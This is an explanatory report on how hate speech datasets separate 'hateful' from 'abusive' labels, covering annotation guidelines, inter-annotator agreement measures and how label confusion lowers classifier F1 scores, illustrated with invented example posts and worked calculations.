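# Ambiguity between abusive and hateful labels in hate speech datasets, and its effect on classifier F1 scores

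## What are hateful and abusive labels, and how are they scored?

A hate speech dataset is a collection of posts, mostly from social media, that people have sorted into classes. Researchers use these datasets to train and test classifiers, which are programs that assign classes to new posts. A common scheme has three classes. The *hateful* label covers posts that attack or demean people because of a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sexual orientation. The *abusive* label covers posts that are profane, insulting or hurtful without attacking or demeaning people on that basis. All other posts are labeled *normal*.

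Classifiers usually score much lower on the hateful class than on the abusive one. Annotators, the people who label the posts, often disagree about which of the two labels a post deserves, and this disagreement may cause the low scores. Hateful posts are also rare, which alone can lower a score. Separating these two effects requires some understanding of how posts are labelled and how scores are calculated.

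### Where the line usually runs

The hateful label usually differs from the abusive label in requiring a protected group as the target. *xList-Hate* (2026) compared definitions of hate speech from international organisations and platforms and found that, despite different wording, they all combine hostile content with a protected group as its target. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) paraphrases the rule of HateCheck, a set of test posts for hate speech classifiers, in a similar way: abuse that does not target a protected group is not hate. Definitions of the abusive class tend to be looser. One that *SMARTER* (2025) reproduces covers rude, obscene or insulting language used to upset or embarrass people.

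Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, looked at 63 datasets and noted that categories such as "offensive" or "uncivil" usually describe a post's tone, not its substance. Hate categories describe whom the post attacks. Every post has a tone, and many also have a target, so one post can easily fit both kinds of label.

Researchers disagree about how hateful and abusive language relate. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) reviews 20 definitions and concludes that all hate speech is offensive, but not all offensive language is hate speech. This would make hateful posts a subset of abusive ones. *Subjective Isms?* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat, 2024) treats hate and offence as separate dimensions and recommends labelling them separately. It argues that a claim such as "women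 need to be protected" carries a sexist stereotype even if many readers take no offence at it. Both views allow a post to be hateful and abusive at once. For example, *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser, 2020) lists a crude post about women that could be labelled offensive, toxic, sexist or hateful.

In a three-class scheme, annotators cannot label a post both abusive and hateful. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) surveyed 135 datasets in *Web(er) of Hate* and counted 24 that make annotators choose exactly one of several classes, and four that let them apply several labels from a flat list. Under the one-label rule, "abusive" in effect means "abusive but not hateful", so the annotator has to decide whether an abusive post is also hateful.

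The names also vary. Some datasets use "offensive" where others use "abusive", and some authors, including Kiritchenko and colleagues, use "abusive" as an umbrella term that includes hate. This report uses "abusive" in the narrower sense, for the class separate from "hateful", even when a dataset calls that class "offensive".

### One post from search to label

Take an invented post: "Stuck behind another Belgian driver. Idiots, the whole country."

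The most common way to gather posts is keyword search, such as searching Twitter for "idiots". Wang and colleagues found it in 73 of their 135 datasets. Researchers search this way because abuse is rare. Vidgen and Derczynski put its share of ordinary online traffic at probably under 1%, depending on the community, so a random sample of 10,000 posts might contain fewer than a hundred abusive ones. After targeted searching, the average dataset in their review was 36.7% abuse of some kind.

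Three annotators read the post, using the same annotation guideline (the definitions, examples and instructions for the task). The first reasons that nationality is a protected characteristic and that the post insults all Belgians, and chooses hateful. The second reads the post as annoyance about traffic and chooses abusive. The third notices only the word "idiots" and also chooses abusive. The post gets the *majority label* abusive by two votes to one, and in many datasets that is the only label later users see.

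A *contested post* is one whose annotators did not all choose the same label. This post is also a *boundary post*, because all three annotators labeled it either hateful or abusive rather than normal.

*HateXplain* (2020), a dataset with the labels hateful, offensive and normal, follows this procedure, with three annotators per post and a majority vote. For 919 posts, the annotators chose three different labels, so there was no majority. Wang and colleagues counted 48 datasets that use a simple majority, 27 that bring in extra annotators and nine that discard disputed posts. Kiritchenko and colleagues mention one team that recorded a statement as hate speech if at least one annotator said it was. Under that rule, the same three votes would make the Belgian post hateful.

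Researchers then split the dataset into parts. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), for instance, uses 80% of the *HateXplain* posts for training, 10% for validation (choosing settings) and 10% for testing. If the Belgian post is in the training part, training adjusts the classifier to label similar posts "abusive". If it is in the test part, the classifier receives only the text, and the researcher compares its output with the recorded label. An output of "hateful" counts as an error, just as it would for a weather report, even though one reader in three chose that label.

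### From labels to F1

A *confusion matrix* lays recorded labels against predicted ones. Here is an invented one for 100 test posts.

| Recorded label | Predicted normal | Predicted abusive | Predicted hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 67 | 3 | 0 | 70 |
| Abusive | 2 | 21 | 1 | 24 |
| Hateful | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 69 | 28 | 3 | 100 |

The classifier labeled 67 + 21 + 2 = 90 of the 100 posts correctly, so its *accuracy* is 90%. It missed four of the six hateful posts, but those errors lowered its accuracy by only four percentage points.

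*Recall* for a class is the share of posts recorded with that label that the classifier labeled correctly, which for hateful is 2 of 6, or 0.33. *Precision* is the share of the classifier's predictions of that class that match the recorded label, which for hateful is 2 of 3, or 0.67. *Per-class F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either one is low. The *f1_score* function in the Python library scikit-learn computes the same quantity from counts, as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP (true positives) is the number of correct predictions of the class, FP (false positives) is the number of wrong predictions of it, and FN (false negatives) is the number of posts in the class that the classifier missed.

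| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Abusive | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Hateful | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

The four hateful posts that the classifier called abusive count twice, as misses for the hateful class and as false alarms for the abusive class. If the classifier had labeled them correctly, hateful F1 would rise from 0.44 to 0.92 and abusive F1 only from 0.81 to 0.88, because four posts are most of the six hateful ones but few compared with the 24 abusive ones. Confusion between the two labels therefore lowers F1 more for the rarer label, whatever the cause.

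Researchers average the per-class scores to get one number for the whole classifier. *Macro F1* is the unweighted average, here 0.74, so the six hateful posts count as much as the 70 normal ones. *Weighted F1* weights each class by its number of posts and comes to 0.90, the same as accuracy to two decimals. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) places weighted F1 close to accuracy in what it measures, so the match is not very surprising. Reporting only weighted F1 can hide very poor performance on the hateful class.

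A second formula is also called macro F1. It takes the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, which gives 0.76 for the table above. The two scores are close here but can differ by as much as 0.5 in extreme cases. Opitz found that macro F1 was the most frequent metric in a sample of 42 papers describing shared tasks, competitions in which teams build classifiers for the same data, but fewer than a quarter of those papers printed a formula.

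F1 also depends on the mix of classes in the test data. Suppose the same classifier is tested on the same six hateful posts but ten times as many normal and abusive ones, and its error rates stay the same. Its one false alarm for hateful becomes ten, so precision falls from 0.67 to 0.17 and hateful F1 halves to 0.22, even though neither the classifier nor the clarity of the labels has changed. A larger share of hateful posts can also raise F1. In an example from Vidgen and Derczynski, a program that labels every post hateful reaches 70% precision and 100% recall on a dataset that is 70% hate speech, which gives an F1 of 0.82 even though the program cannot distinguish hateful posts from others. Hateful F1 scores from datasets with different class mixes are therefore not directly comparable.

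### Measuring agreement between annotators

*Inter-annotator agreement* is how often different annotators give a post the same label. The simplest measure is *percentage agreement*, the share of posts that two annotators label the same way. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, that percentage agreement can overstate reliability, especially when the classes are unbalanced, because some matches happen by chance.

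*Cohen's kappa* measures how much two annotators agree beyond what would be expected by chance. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Chance agreement is how often the two would be expected to agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two annotators sort 100 posts into hateful and not hateful. Each marks five as hateful, but they pick different fives. They agree that the other 90 are not hateful, so percentage agreement is 90%. Chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. If each had instead marked 50 posts as hateful, with 45 in common, percentage agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would drop to 0.5 and kappa would be 0.80.

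The effect also appears in real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two veterinary specialists who judged the left eyes of 60 dogs as fit or unfit for breeding. They agreed on 53, or 88%, yet kappa was 0.18 because nearly every eye passed. When the data were rearranged to make the two classes about equal while keeping the 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

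In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media commentary on AI harms, kappa fell to 0.000 on subsets where one annotator gave the most common answer every time. The paper treats this as an artefact and also reports Gwet's AC1, which unbalanced classes affect less. Relying on AC1 is reasonable if the common class is the one that matters. With hate speech the rare class matters most, and a high AC1 is not very reassuring because it can occur even when annotators never agree that any given example belongs to that class.

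One remedy, suggested by Kowalska and colleagues, is to report agreement for each class separately. Their two examiners reached 94% agreement on "fit" but only 22% on "unfit". Agreement on a class is twice the number of cases where both examiners chose it, divided by the sum of the number of times each examiner chose it. This is the F1 formula, with a second person's labels used in place of the classifier's predictions.

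Cohen's kappa handles two annotators. *Fleiss' kappa* works for larger groups, provided every post has the same number of labels. *Krippendorff's alpha* also allows missing labels, and it is calculated from disagreement instead of agreement. Alpha equals 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). For the two annotators with different sets of five posts, alpha is about −0.05, like kappa. *Disagreeing Rationales* reports an alpha of 0.42 for the labels in *HateXplain*, which means the annotators disagreed 58% as often as chance would predict. In its usual form for unordered classes, alpha gives a split between hateful and abusive the same weight as a split between hateful and normal, so a low value does not show which classes the annotators found hard to distinguish.

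### One rule, or many opinions

The meaning of disagreement between annotators depends on what the dataset's makers wanted from them. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) separate two aims in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In *prescriptive* annotation, annotators apply one written rule and keep their own views out of it, which suits a platform enforcing a content policy. In *descriptive* annotation, they give their own views, as in a survey, which suits research into how opinions differ. On the same 200 posts, labelled hateful or not, agreement (kappa) was 0.20 among annotators giving their personal view and 0.78 among those with a detailed guideline.

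If the aim is prescriptive, either an annotator mislabeled the Belgian post or the guideline was incomplete. If the guideline protects nationality and makes no exception for complaints about traffic, the first annotator was right and the majority label is *label noise*, meaning a recorded label that differs from the one the guideline would give if applied correctly. If the aim is descriptive, no annotator was wrong, and the two-to-one split is itself the result, so keeping only the majority label discards it.

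Cercas Curry and colleagues object to descriptive annotation of hate because it treats all opinions about what is racist or sexist as equally valid. They would leave offence to personal judgement but base judgements of hate on a society's norms. But it is hard to write a prescriptive rule that covers every case. Röttger and colleagues concede that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation, and annotators fill the gaps with their own judgement.

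According to Röttger and colleagues, most dataset makers have not clearly chosen either aim. Vidgen and Derczynski found detailed guidelines for only 16 of the 63 datasets they examined, and none for 27. Without the guideline, an outsider cannot tell whether the Belgian post's label is a mistake or a fair record of what most readers thought.

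## How do annotation guidelines separate hateful from abusive?

The annotation guidelines for several well-known datasets are at least partly public. They distinguish hateful from abusive posts differently, and under some of them a single post can meet both definitions.

### Hate speech, and an "offensive" remainder

In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) wanted to separate hate speech from other crude language, because keyword methods flagged any post containing a listed term. They defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards "a targeted group", or that is intended to be derogatory, to humiliate or to insult the group's members. The definition also covers threats and incitement to violence, but limiting it to those would have missed a large share of hate speech.

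Davidson et al. (2017) searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, an online lexicon of terms that internet users had identified as hate speech. They collected the timelines of the 33,458 users they found and drew a random sample of about 25,000 tweets containing a term from the lexicon. Workers on the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower then gave each tweet one of three labels: hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. At least three people labelled each tweet. The final dataset has 24,802 tweets with a majority label, of which 5% are hate speech and 76% are offensive.

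The workers received the definition, a paragraph explaining it further, and an instruction to consider context as well as words. A word, however offensive, did not necessarily make a tweet hate speech. Davidson and colleagues had in mind cases such as African Americans using a variant of a racial slur in everyday talk, people quoting rap lyrics, and teenagers using homophobic slurs while playing video games. To apply the rule, an annotator needs some idea of who is speaking and why, but a single tweet often reveals little about either.

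The instruction did not always work. Most of the coders who labelled one tweet marked it as hate speech, even though it criticised the name of the Redskins, an American football team, as racist. Davidson and colleagues suspected that coders had skimmed such tweets and picked out words that looked hateful.

The "offensive" class is defined only by its name and covers whatever an annotator finds offensive but does not consider hate speech. A post that is both offensive and hateful is therefore labelled hateful, but the border between offensive and harmless posts depends on each annotator's own sense of offence. Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, call the definitions vague and repeat an earlier critic's question, "Offensive for whom?"

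The hate speech definition also has no list of protected characteristics. The Facebook and Twitter policies that Davidson and colleagues drew on mention race, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation, but the definition refers only to "a targeted group". The Belgian post from the previous section insults the members of a group, so it is hate speech if Belgians count as a targeted group, but the definition has no criteria for deciding whether they do.

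Davidson and colleagues found that coders tended to label racist and homophobic terms as hateful but sexist terms as only offensive, which they attributed to social bias. The definition may have contributed, since it did not list protected groups or state that an insult to women could be hate speech, but they did not test a version that named gender.

Later users of a dataset sometimes cannot see the instructions its annotators received. According to *To Jev or Not?*, the instructions for *HateXplain* are unpublished, so that paper paraphrases the Davidson definitions instead. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) supplies a different definition for the same dataset, with race, religion, gender and sexual orientation as examples of protected attributes. It describes offensive language as abusive or insulting language that "does not necessarily meet the criteria of hate speech". Read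 literally, this wording allows a post to be both offensive and hateful. A classifier prompted with either version may be applying definitions that the annotators never saw.

### From seven labels to four

Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, objected that earlier researchers used labels for inappropriate speech interchangeably or chose among them without giving reasons. They started with seven labels and used annotators' behaviour to determine which ones people could tell apart. They took the definitions from earlier papers and from the Cambridge and Black's Law dictionaries, and annotators had to confirm that they had read them.

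| Starting label | Definition, shortened |
|---|---|
| Offensive | Profane, very rude or vulgar language that uses hurtful words to insult a targeted person or group |
| Abusive | Very rude or hurtful language, using profanity, that can debase someone or something or show intense emotion |
| Hateful | Hatred towards a targeted person or group, or language meant to demean or insult a group's members, based on attributes such as race, religion, ethnic origin, sexual orientation, disability or gender |
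| Aggressive | Overt, angry and often violent interaction, intended to harm or upset people who find it derogatory, harmful or unwanted |
| Cyberbullying | Force, threats or coercion to abuse, embarrass or dominate others, typically repeated |
| Spam | Advertising, adult products, malicious links, phishing and the like |
| Normal | Everything else |

The hateful definition keeps much of Davidson's wording and adds a list of characteristics. The offensive and abusive definitions are hard to tell apart. Offensive language must be meant to insult someone, whereas abusive language only has to show strong feeling. Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, almost reverse this distinction. They describe abusive language as having a strong element of intention and offensive language as the broader category, and they place hate speech inside both.

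In the first exploratory round, five annotators judged each of 300 tweets. They first labeled the tweet normal, spam or inappropriate. If they chose inappropriate, they could tick one or more of the five remaining labels or suggest another. Most tweets were normal or spam, so the round gave little information about the other five labels.

The second round therefore used only the 88 tweets that annotators had already marked as inappropriate with high agreement. At least ten people, and usually about 20, judged each tweet. They disagreed about what kind of inappropriate content most of the tweets contained.

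Founta and colleagues then measured how closely the votes for different labels were related. For each label, they listed the number of votes it received on each tweet. They compared two lists by *cosine similarity*, which is calculated by multiplying the two numbers for each tweet, adding up the products, and dividing by the product of the lists' lengths (a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers). The result is 0 if no tweet received votes for both labels, and 1 if the votes for one label are always the same multiple of the votes for the other.

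| Pair of labels | Round one, 300 tweets | Round two, 88 tweets | After the merger, 300 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive and abusive | 0.54 | 0.74 | merged |
| Abusive and hateful | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Offensive and hateful | 0.41 | 0.54 | merged |
| Abusive and aggressive | 0.48 | 0.45 | merged |

Founta and colleagues found that offensive and abusive were the most similar pair of labels in both exploratory rounds. Abusive and hateful came second in round two, so by this measure abusive was closer to hateful than to aggressive. They still merged offensive, abusive and aggressive into one label and kept hateful separate.

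Part of their reason was correlation, which shows whether tweets with more votes than usual for one label also have more than usual for another. Cosine similarity can be high without any correlation. For example, if three tweets receive 10, 8 and 10 votes for abusive and 2, 5 and 8 for hateful, the cosine similarity is 0.89 because both labels receive votes on all three tweets, but the correlation is zero. In round two, Pearson's correlation was 0.32 for offensive and abusive, which was statistically significant, and 0.13 for abusive and hateful, which was not. It was only 0.01 for abusive and aggressive, although two rank-based measures found a significant link, as did all three measures in round one.

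The other reason was that only the hateful definition describes its target groups. This is a sensible basis for a separate label, but it doesn't mean that annotators could apply the distinction. Founta and colleagues noted that the hateful label often appeared alongside other labels, and took this as a sign of confusion.

They dropped cyberbullying because annotators rarely chose it, and because the repetition it involves is hard to see in a single tweet. They ran a separate annotation campaign with each of the three old names for the merged class, got similar results, and chose "abusive". The final labels were abusive, hateful, normal and spam.

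A validation round on the original 300 tweets produced much higher agreement, which Founta and colleagues attributed largely to the simpler task. The similarity between abusive and hateful was 0.38, compared with 0.32 on the same tweets in round one. An earlier figure of 0.62 came from the 88 inappropriate tweets, so it is not directly comparable. Merging offensive, abusive and aggressive into one label removed the confusion among them but did little, if anything, to separate that label from hateful.

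For the full dataset, five annotators judged each of 80,000 tweets. Seven-eighths were a random sample, after filtering. The rest had strongly negative sentiment and at least one offensive word, and were added because a random sample contained so little abuse. Annotators chose "abusive" in 11% of all judgements and "hateful" in 7.5%.

### Two definitions that fit, one label to give

Another invented post, "Damn Belgians. Stupid, the lot of them.", fits both definitions, and neither definition excludes the other. The post fits the definition of abusive because it is rude, contains a mild profanity and debases people, and it fits the definition of hateful because it insults members of a group for where they come from. Almost any hateful post with a swear word in it will also fit both.

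A hateful post without profanity, such as a calm statement that some ethnic group should not be allowed to vote, does not meet the original definition of abusive, but it might fit the merged class. Founta and colleagues printed no new definition for that class, which combined the abusive label with the offensive and aggressive labels. The offensive label covered very rude language meant to insult "a targeted individual or group", and the aggressive label did not require profanity. Together, the three definitions cover most hateful posts.

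In the exploratory rounds, an annotator could have ticked both labels. The final rounds appear to have required one label per tweet, since the paper reports how many of the five annotators agreed on "the label", though it does not state the requirement outright. The published definitions include no rule for a post that fits both, so two careful annotators might follow the guideline and still disagree, one choosing hateful because it is more specific and the other choosing abusive because it plainly applies.

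### A narrower abusive class

Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) built the *AfriHate* datasets in 15 African languages from tweets posted between 2012 and 2023. They found tweets mainly through keywords, some of which came from native speakers and from followers of social media influencers. They trained native speakers as annotators instead of using crowdworkers, and another native speaker oversaw quality for each language. Local knowledge matters because a word like *aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south.

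Annotators chose one of three labels: hate, abusive/offensive, or neutral. The guideline defines hate as language that expresses hatred towards a group or individual based on race, ethnicity, religion, gender, sexual orientation "or other characteristics". Abusive language is rude, insulting or belittling, and "intended to offend or harm an individual". Requiring an individual target makes this class much narrower than Founta's. An insult to a whole ethnic group is not aimed at an individual, so only the hate label fits.

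The two definitions still overlap on insults to one person. If someone calls a neighbour a filthy member of some ethnic group, the post is meant to offend an individual and also expresses hatred based on ethnicity. The printed guideline has no order of precedence for the two labels. It also classes threats of violence as hate without mentioning any protected characteristic, so a threat between two people arguing over money could, on a literal reading, count as hate.

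Annotators who chose hate also had to mark the target: ethnicity, politics, gender, disability, religion or other. Muhammad and colleagues did not ask for the targets of abusive tweets, since these tweets are often generic or aimed at individuals. The extra question probably helps annotators separate the two labels, because an annotator who cannot name a target has a reason to reconsider choosing hate. But the guideline describes several of these targets using the word "offensive", as in offensive tweets towards a particular gender, and that word is also part of the abusive label's name.

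Guidelines that count political affiliation as a target of hate can label many tweets hateful that other guidelines would label abusive. Neither the Davidson nor the Founta definition mentions political affiliation, but AfriHate's examples of hate include a Yorùbá tweet that insults everyone in the APC, a Nigerian political party. Under Founta's wording, the same tweet would more naturally be abusive, or perhaps normal. In the Tigrinya data, 2,251 of the 2,940 hateful tweets target politics. Hateful tweets outnumber abusive ones there by almost three to one, whereas in Davidson's data abusive tweets outnumber hateful ones by about fifteen to one. The definition explains only part of this contrast because the sampling also differed. The content of the hateful class differs too, with mostly political attacks in the Tigrinya data and mostly racist and homophobic slurs in Davidson's.

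The guideline for *ParsHate* (2026), a dataset of Persian tweets, defines offensive language as vulgar or profane language that does not target a group based on identity, or as an insult to a specific individual. Its example is a tweet calling a named man idiotic. Under this definition, profanity aimed at an ethnic group cannot be labeled merely offensive. An insult to one person because of their ethnicity is still hard to classify, and according to the guideline, hate speech and offensive language can overlap.

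### Who the target is and how openly the post attacks

In *Understanding Abuse*, Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017) criticised annotation guidelines for contradicting each other. Some messages labelled as hate speech in Waseem and Hovy's 2016 dataset would be only derogatory or offensive under the scheme used for the Davidson dataset, which three of the four researchers had also worked on. Instead of using the disputed labels, their typology classifies abuse by whether it is directed at a specific person or entity or at a generalised group, and by whether it is explicit or implicit.

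| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| **Directed** | A user receives an insult with a swear word in it | Sarcastic praise of someone's "breathtaking" intelligence |
| **Generalised** | A post uses a racial slur about a whole group | A post complains about "terrorists" and wants to "send them all back home", meaning an ethnic group |

Asking the questions separately is useful because annotators often confuse them. Profanity is evidence that abuse is explicit, but it does not identify the target. The complaint about "terrorists" contains no swear word, so an annotator looking for crude language may label it normal, while one who works out whom "them" refers to may label it hateful. A post can satisfy both definitions in Founta's scheme because the word "profanity" in the abusive definition concerns explicitness, while the list of groups in the hateful definition concerns the target.

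The typology does not separate hateful from abusive language. Waseem and colleagues put a tweet that attacks one user with racial and homophobic slurs in the same cell as an ordinary personal insult, because both are directed and explicit. Only the first attacks the person for belonging to a protected group. Telling the two apart requires considering the reason for the attack, which the typology's two distinctions (directed or generalised, explicit or implicit) do not cover.

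Waseem and colleagues expected generalised abuse to be harder to label than abuse with an identifiable victim. They also reported conflicting evidence on whether longer guidelines help, citing one earlier study in which more detail did not make non-experts more reliable. In a later experiment by Röttger and colleagues, however, agreement was far higher with a detailed guideline than without one.

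### One name, different posts

If guidelines differ this much, classes with the same name may contain different posts. Fortuna and colleagues tested this on six English-language datasets, including Davidson's but not Founta's, and began by comparing the written definitions. The 2016 dataset by Waseem and Hovy has eleven criteria for hate speech, and the first is the use of a sexist or racial slur. Under the Davidson instruction, a slur alone is not enough to make a tweet hateful. A tweet that quotes a rap lyric containing a slur could therefore be labeled hateful in one dataset and offensive in the other, even if both sets of annotators followed their rules.

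Fortuna and colleagues preferred the longer definition because it tries to list the cases. It is more explicit, but some of its criteria need as much judgement as Davidson's wording. One covers criticism of a minority "without a well founded argument", and annotators can easily disagree about what is well founded.

They then compared the posts themselves. They used FastText to turn each word into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words used in similar ways. They averaged the word vectors in each post, then averaged the post vectors in each class. Davidson's hate speech class was close to the hate speech class of HatEval, a dataset about immigrants and women, and to the "identity hate" class in a set of Wikipedia comments. It was further from the hate speech, racism and sexism classes of Waseem and Hovy.

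Davidson's *offensive* class was close to the misogyny class of another dataset, which fits the coders' habit of labeling sexist language as only offensive. Combining the datasets by label name would teach a classifier that similar posts about women are hateful in one dataset but not in the other.

A weakness of the method is that averaged word vectors reflect topic and vocabulary. The datasets came from different searches, and two of the six came from Facebook and Wikipedia instead of Twitter, so their classes would differ somewhat even if every annotator had used the same guideline. The distances show that the contents differ, but not how much of the difference comes from the definitions.

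Labels can also be inconsistent within one dataset. In the Wikipedia comments, "identity hate", "insult", "obscene" and "threat" are supposed to be subtypes of "toxic", and annotators may give a comment both a subtype label and the toxic label. However, Fortuna and colleagues found 54 comments labeled "identity hate" and 301 labeled "insult" that were not labeled "toxic".

### What dataset papers report

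Not every dataset can be examined in this way. Wang and colleagues surveyed 135 datasets and found that 23 (17%) have no definition of hate speech, 71 (53%) adopt an earlier one and 41 (30%) have their own. By contrast, *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) reports that very few computer science papers state their definition explicitly. However, it covers hate speech detection research in general, and people who build a dataset have more reason to define their terms than people who use one.

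A definition in a paper also gives much less detail than a guideline. Of the definitions Wang and colleagues found, 60% specify the basis for hate, such as identity or group membership, and 36% refer to intent. Most schemes use this basis to separate hateful posts from abusive ones, so about 40% of the definitions omit the most useful information for making that distinction.

Borrowing a definition saves work and could make datasets more comparable, but it can also bring in a list of protected groups that suits another place. In *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions*, Korre, Muti and colleagues (2024) collected 493 definitions from laws, platforms, dictionaries, Wikipedia and research papers, and found that 17 of 30 research papers had borrowed theirs. One borrowed definition, used for a dataset of Levantine Arabic, includes gender and sexual orientation, which are absent from the legal definitions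 they examined for Syria, Jordan and Israel. Annotators from the region might not agree with the borrowed definition about who is protected.

Dataset papers also often omit how annotators applied the guideline's wording in practice. Wang and colleagues found no clear account of quality checks for about half of the datasets. Annotators or researchers met to discuss difficult cases in 24 projects, but only ten papers mention changing the guideline as a result. In the other projects, annotators may have agreed on how to label a recurring kind of borderline post without recording the decision.

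Fortuna and colleagues want the field to converge on clear, distinct categories. Wang and colleagues think a complete definition of hate speech may not exist, and would prefer that researchers document the assumptions behind their own definitions. Both approaches require wording precise enough for an outsider to apply, and the guidelines above fall short of that in four ways.

| Gap in the wording | Dataset example | What the annotator has to settle alone |
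|---|---|---|
| One label contains most of the other | Founta and colleagues: profane language that debases someone is abusive, whatever the reason for the attack | Whether "Damn Belgians. Stupid, the lot of them" is abusive or hateful, when it meets both definitions |
| The class is only a remainder | Davidson and colleagues: "offensive but not hate speech" | How crude a harmless tweet must be before it counts as offensive |
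| The definition lists no protected groups | Davidson and colleagues: hatred towards "a targeted group" | Whether women, Belgians or supporters of a party are such a group |
| No rule for posts that fit both labels | Muhammad and colleagues: one choice between hate and abusive | Which label to give an ethnic insult aimed at one person |

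## How often do annotators disagree about the two labels, and why?

Annotators disagreed about roughly a third of the posts in the Davidson dataset and about half of those in *HateXplain*. Most papers report disagreement over all the labels together, so only a few published figures are specific to the hateful and abusive labels.

### How the votes split

In the dataset by Davidson and colleagues, annotators agreed unanimously on the hateful label far less often than on the other two.

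| Label | Tweets with this majority label | Tweets with this label from every annotator | Unanimous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 5% | 1.3% | 26% |
| Offensive | 76% | 53% | 70% |
| Neither | 16.6% | 11.8% | 71% |

The crowdsourcing platform gave an agreement score of 92%, but the paper does not explain how the platform calculated it. If three people labelled every tweet, the splits above mean that two annotators of the same tweet agreed about 77% of the time.

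The low figure for hate speech suggests that annotators found this label vaguer, but a label can also get a low figure just because it is rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 tweets are clearly hateful and 980 clearly abusive, and that each of three annotators picks the wrong label 12% of the time, at random. About 58 tweets would then get a hateful majority, and 39 of those would actually be abusive. Only 26% of the hateful majority labels would be unanimous, against 71% of the abusive ones. These percentages nearly match Davidson's, even though the annotators in the example find both labels equally easy. The real annotators may well have found hate speech harder to judge, but we can't tell from the vote splits alone.

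In the dataset by Founta and colleagues, at least four of the five annotators agreed on 55.9% of the tweets, and three agreed on 36.6%. For the other 7.5%, the winning label had only two votes. Founta and colleagues describe the overall agreement as very strong. However, the figures cover all four labels, and more than 80% of the individual votes were for normal or spam, so they are weak evidence of how often annotators agreed on hateful or abusive.

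*To Target or Not to Target* (Verma, Chhaya and Vinay, 2020) counts the votes behind each label in a version of the same dataset with about 100,000 tweets. Normal labels averaged 3.90 votes out of five, abusive labels 3.53, spam labels 3.47 and hateful labels 2.95. An average below three means some tweets were labeled hateful although only two of five annotators thought they were. Hateful is again the rarest label, at 5% of tweets, so rarity may account for part of this difference too.

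Muhammad and colleagues report Randolph's free-marginal kappa for the 15 languages in *AfriHate*. This measure assumes that annotators choosing at random would pick each label equally often, so with three labels they would agree one-third of the time. The scores range from 0.46, which means that two annotators of a tweet agreed about 64% of the time, to 0.81, which means they agreed about 87% of the time.

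| Did annotators first select tweets likely to be hateful or abusive? | Kappa by language | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Kinyarwanda 0.81, Zulu 0.81, Igbo 0.80, Hausa 0.75, Twi 0.75, Nigerian Pidgin 0.65, Xhosa 0.62, Moroccan Arabic 0.61 | 0.73 |
| No | Algerian Arabic 0.68, Yorùbá 0.68, Amharic 0.63, Oromo 0.63, Swahili 0.55, Somali 0.46, Tigrinya 0.46 | 0.58 |

Muhammad and colleagues suggest that the selection step explains the high agreement in languages such as Hausa and Zulu. That seems plausible, since people looking for likely abuse tend to pick the obvious cases. If so, a low score for Somali or Tigrinya is weak evidence that speakers of those languages disagree more about hate. The scores also cover all three labels, not just hateful and abusive.

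### Contested posts in HateXplain

*HateXplain* provides every annotator's label, so other researchers can see which labels people disagreed about. It reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46, slightly higher than the 0.42 that *Disagreeing Rationales* gives for the same data.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) found that 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts were contested. On 405 of the 950 contested posts in the test set (42.6%), annotators were split only between hateful and abusive. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that disagreement concentrates at the boundary between these labels because annotators have different thresholds for hate.

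They support this with a chi-square test (χ² = 135.2, two degrees of freedom, p < 0.0001), but the test compares how often annotators disagreed about posts with each majority label, so it doesn't test this claim.

| Majority label | Contested posts | All posts | Share contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive ("offensive") | 372 | 548 | 67.9% |
| Hateful | 300 | 594 | 50.5% |
| Normal | 278 | 782 | 35.5% |

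The result shows that the rate of disagreement depends on the class. It does not test whether 405 boundary posts out of 950 are more than one would expect. (The class totals add up to 1,924 posts, although the paper gives the size of the test set as 1,892.)

All 950 contested posts in *HateXplain* have a majority label, so each is a two-to-one split between two labels. As a rough baseline, if annotators had chosen labels at random in proportion to the class sizes in the table, about 24% of these splits would have been between hateful and abusive. The actual share is about 43% (405 posts), which supports the claim that disagreement is concentrated between those two labels. But the other 545 posts each had at least one vote for normal, so most of the contested posts involve the normal label.

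In *HateXplain*, annotators disagree most about the abusive label, whereas in Davidson's data they disagreed most about the hateful label. The two classes are about the same size in *HateXplain*, so rarity has little effect. Abusive is also the middle category in severity, so annotators who disagree with it can choose either a milder or a more severe label.

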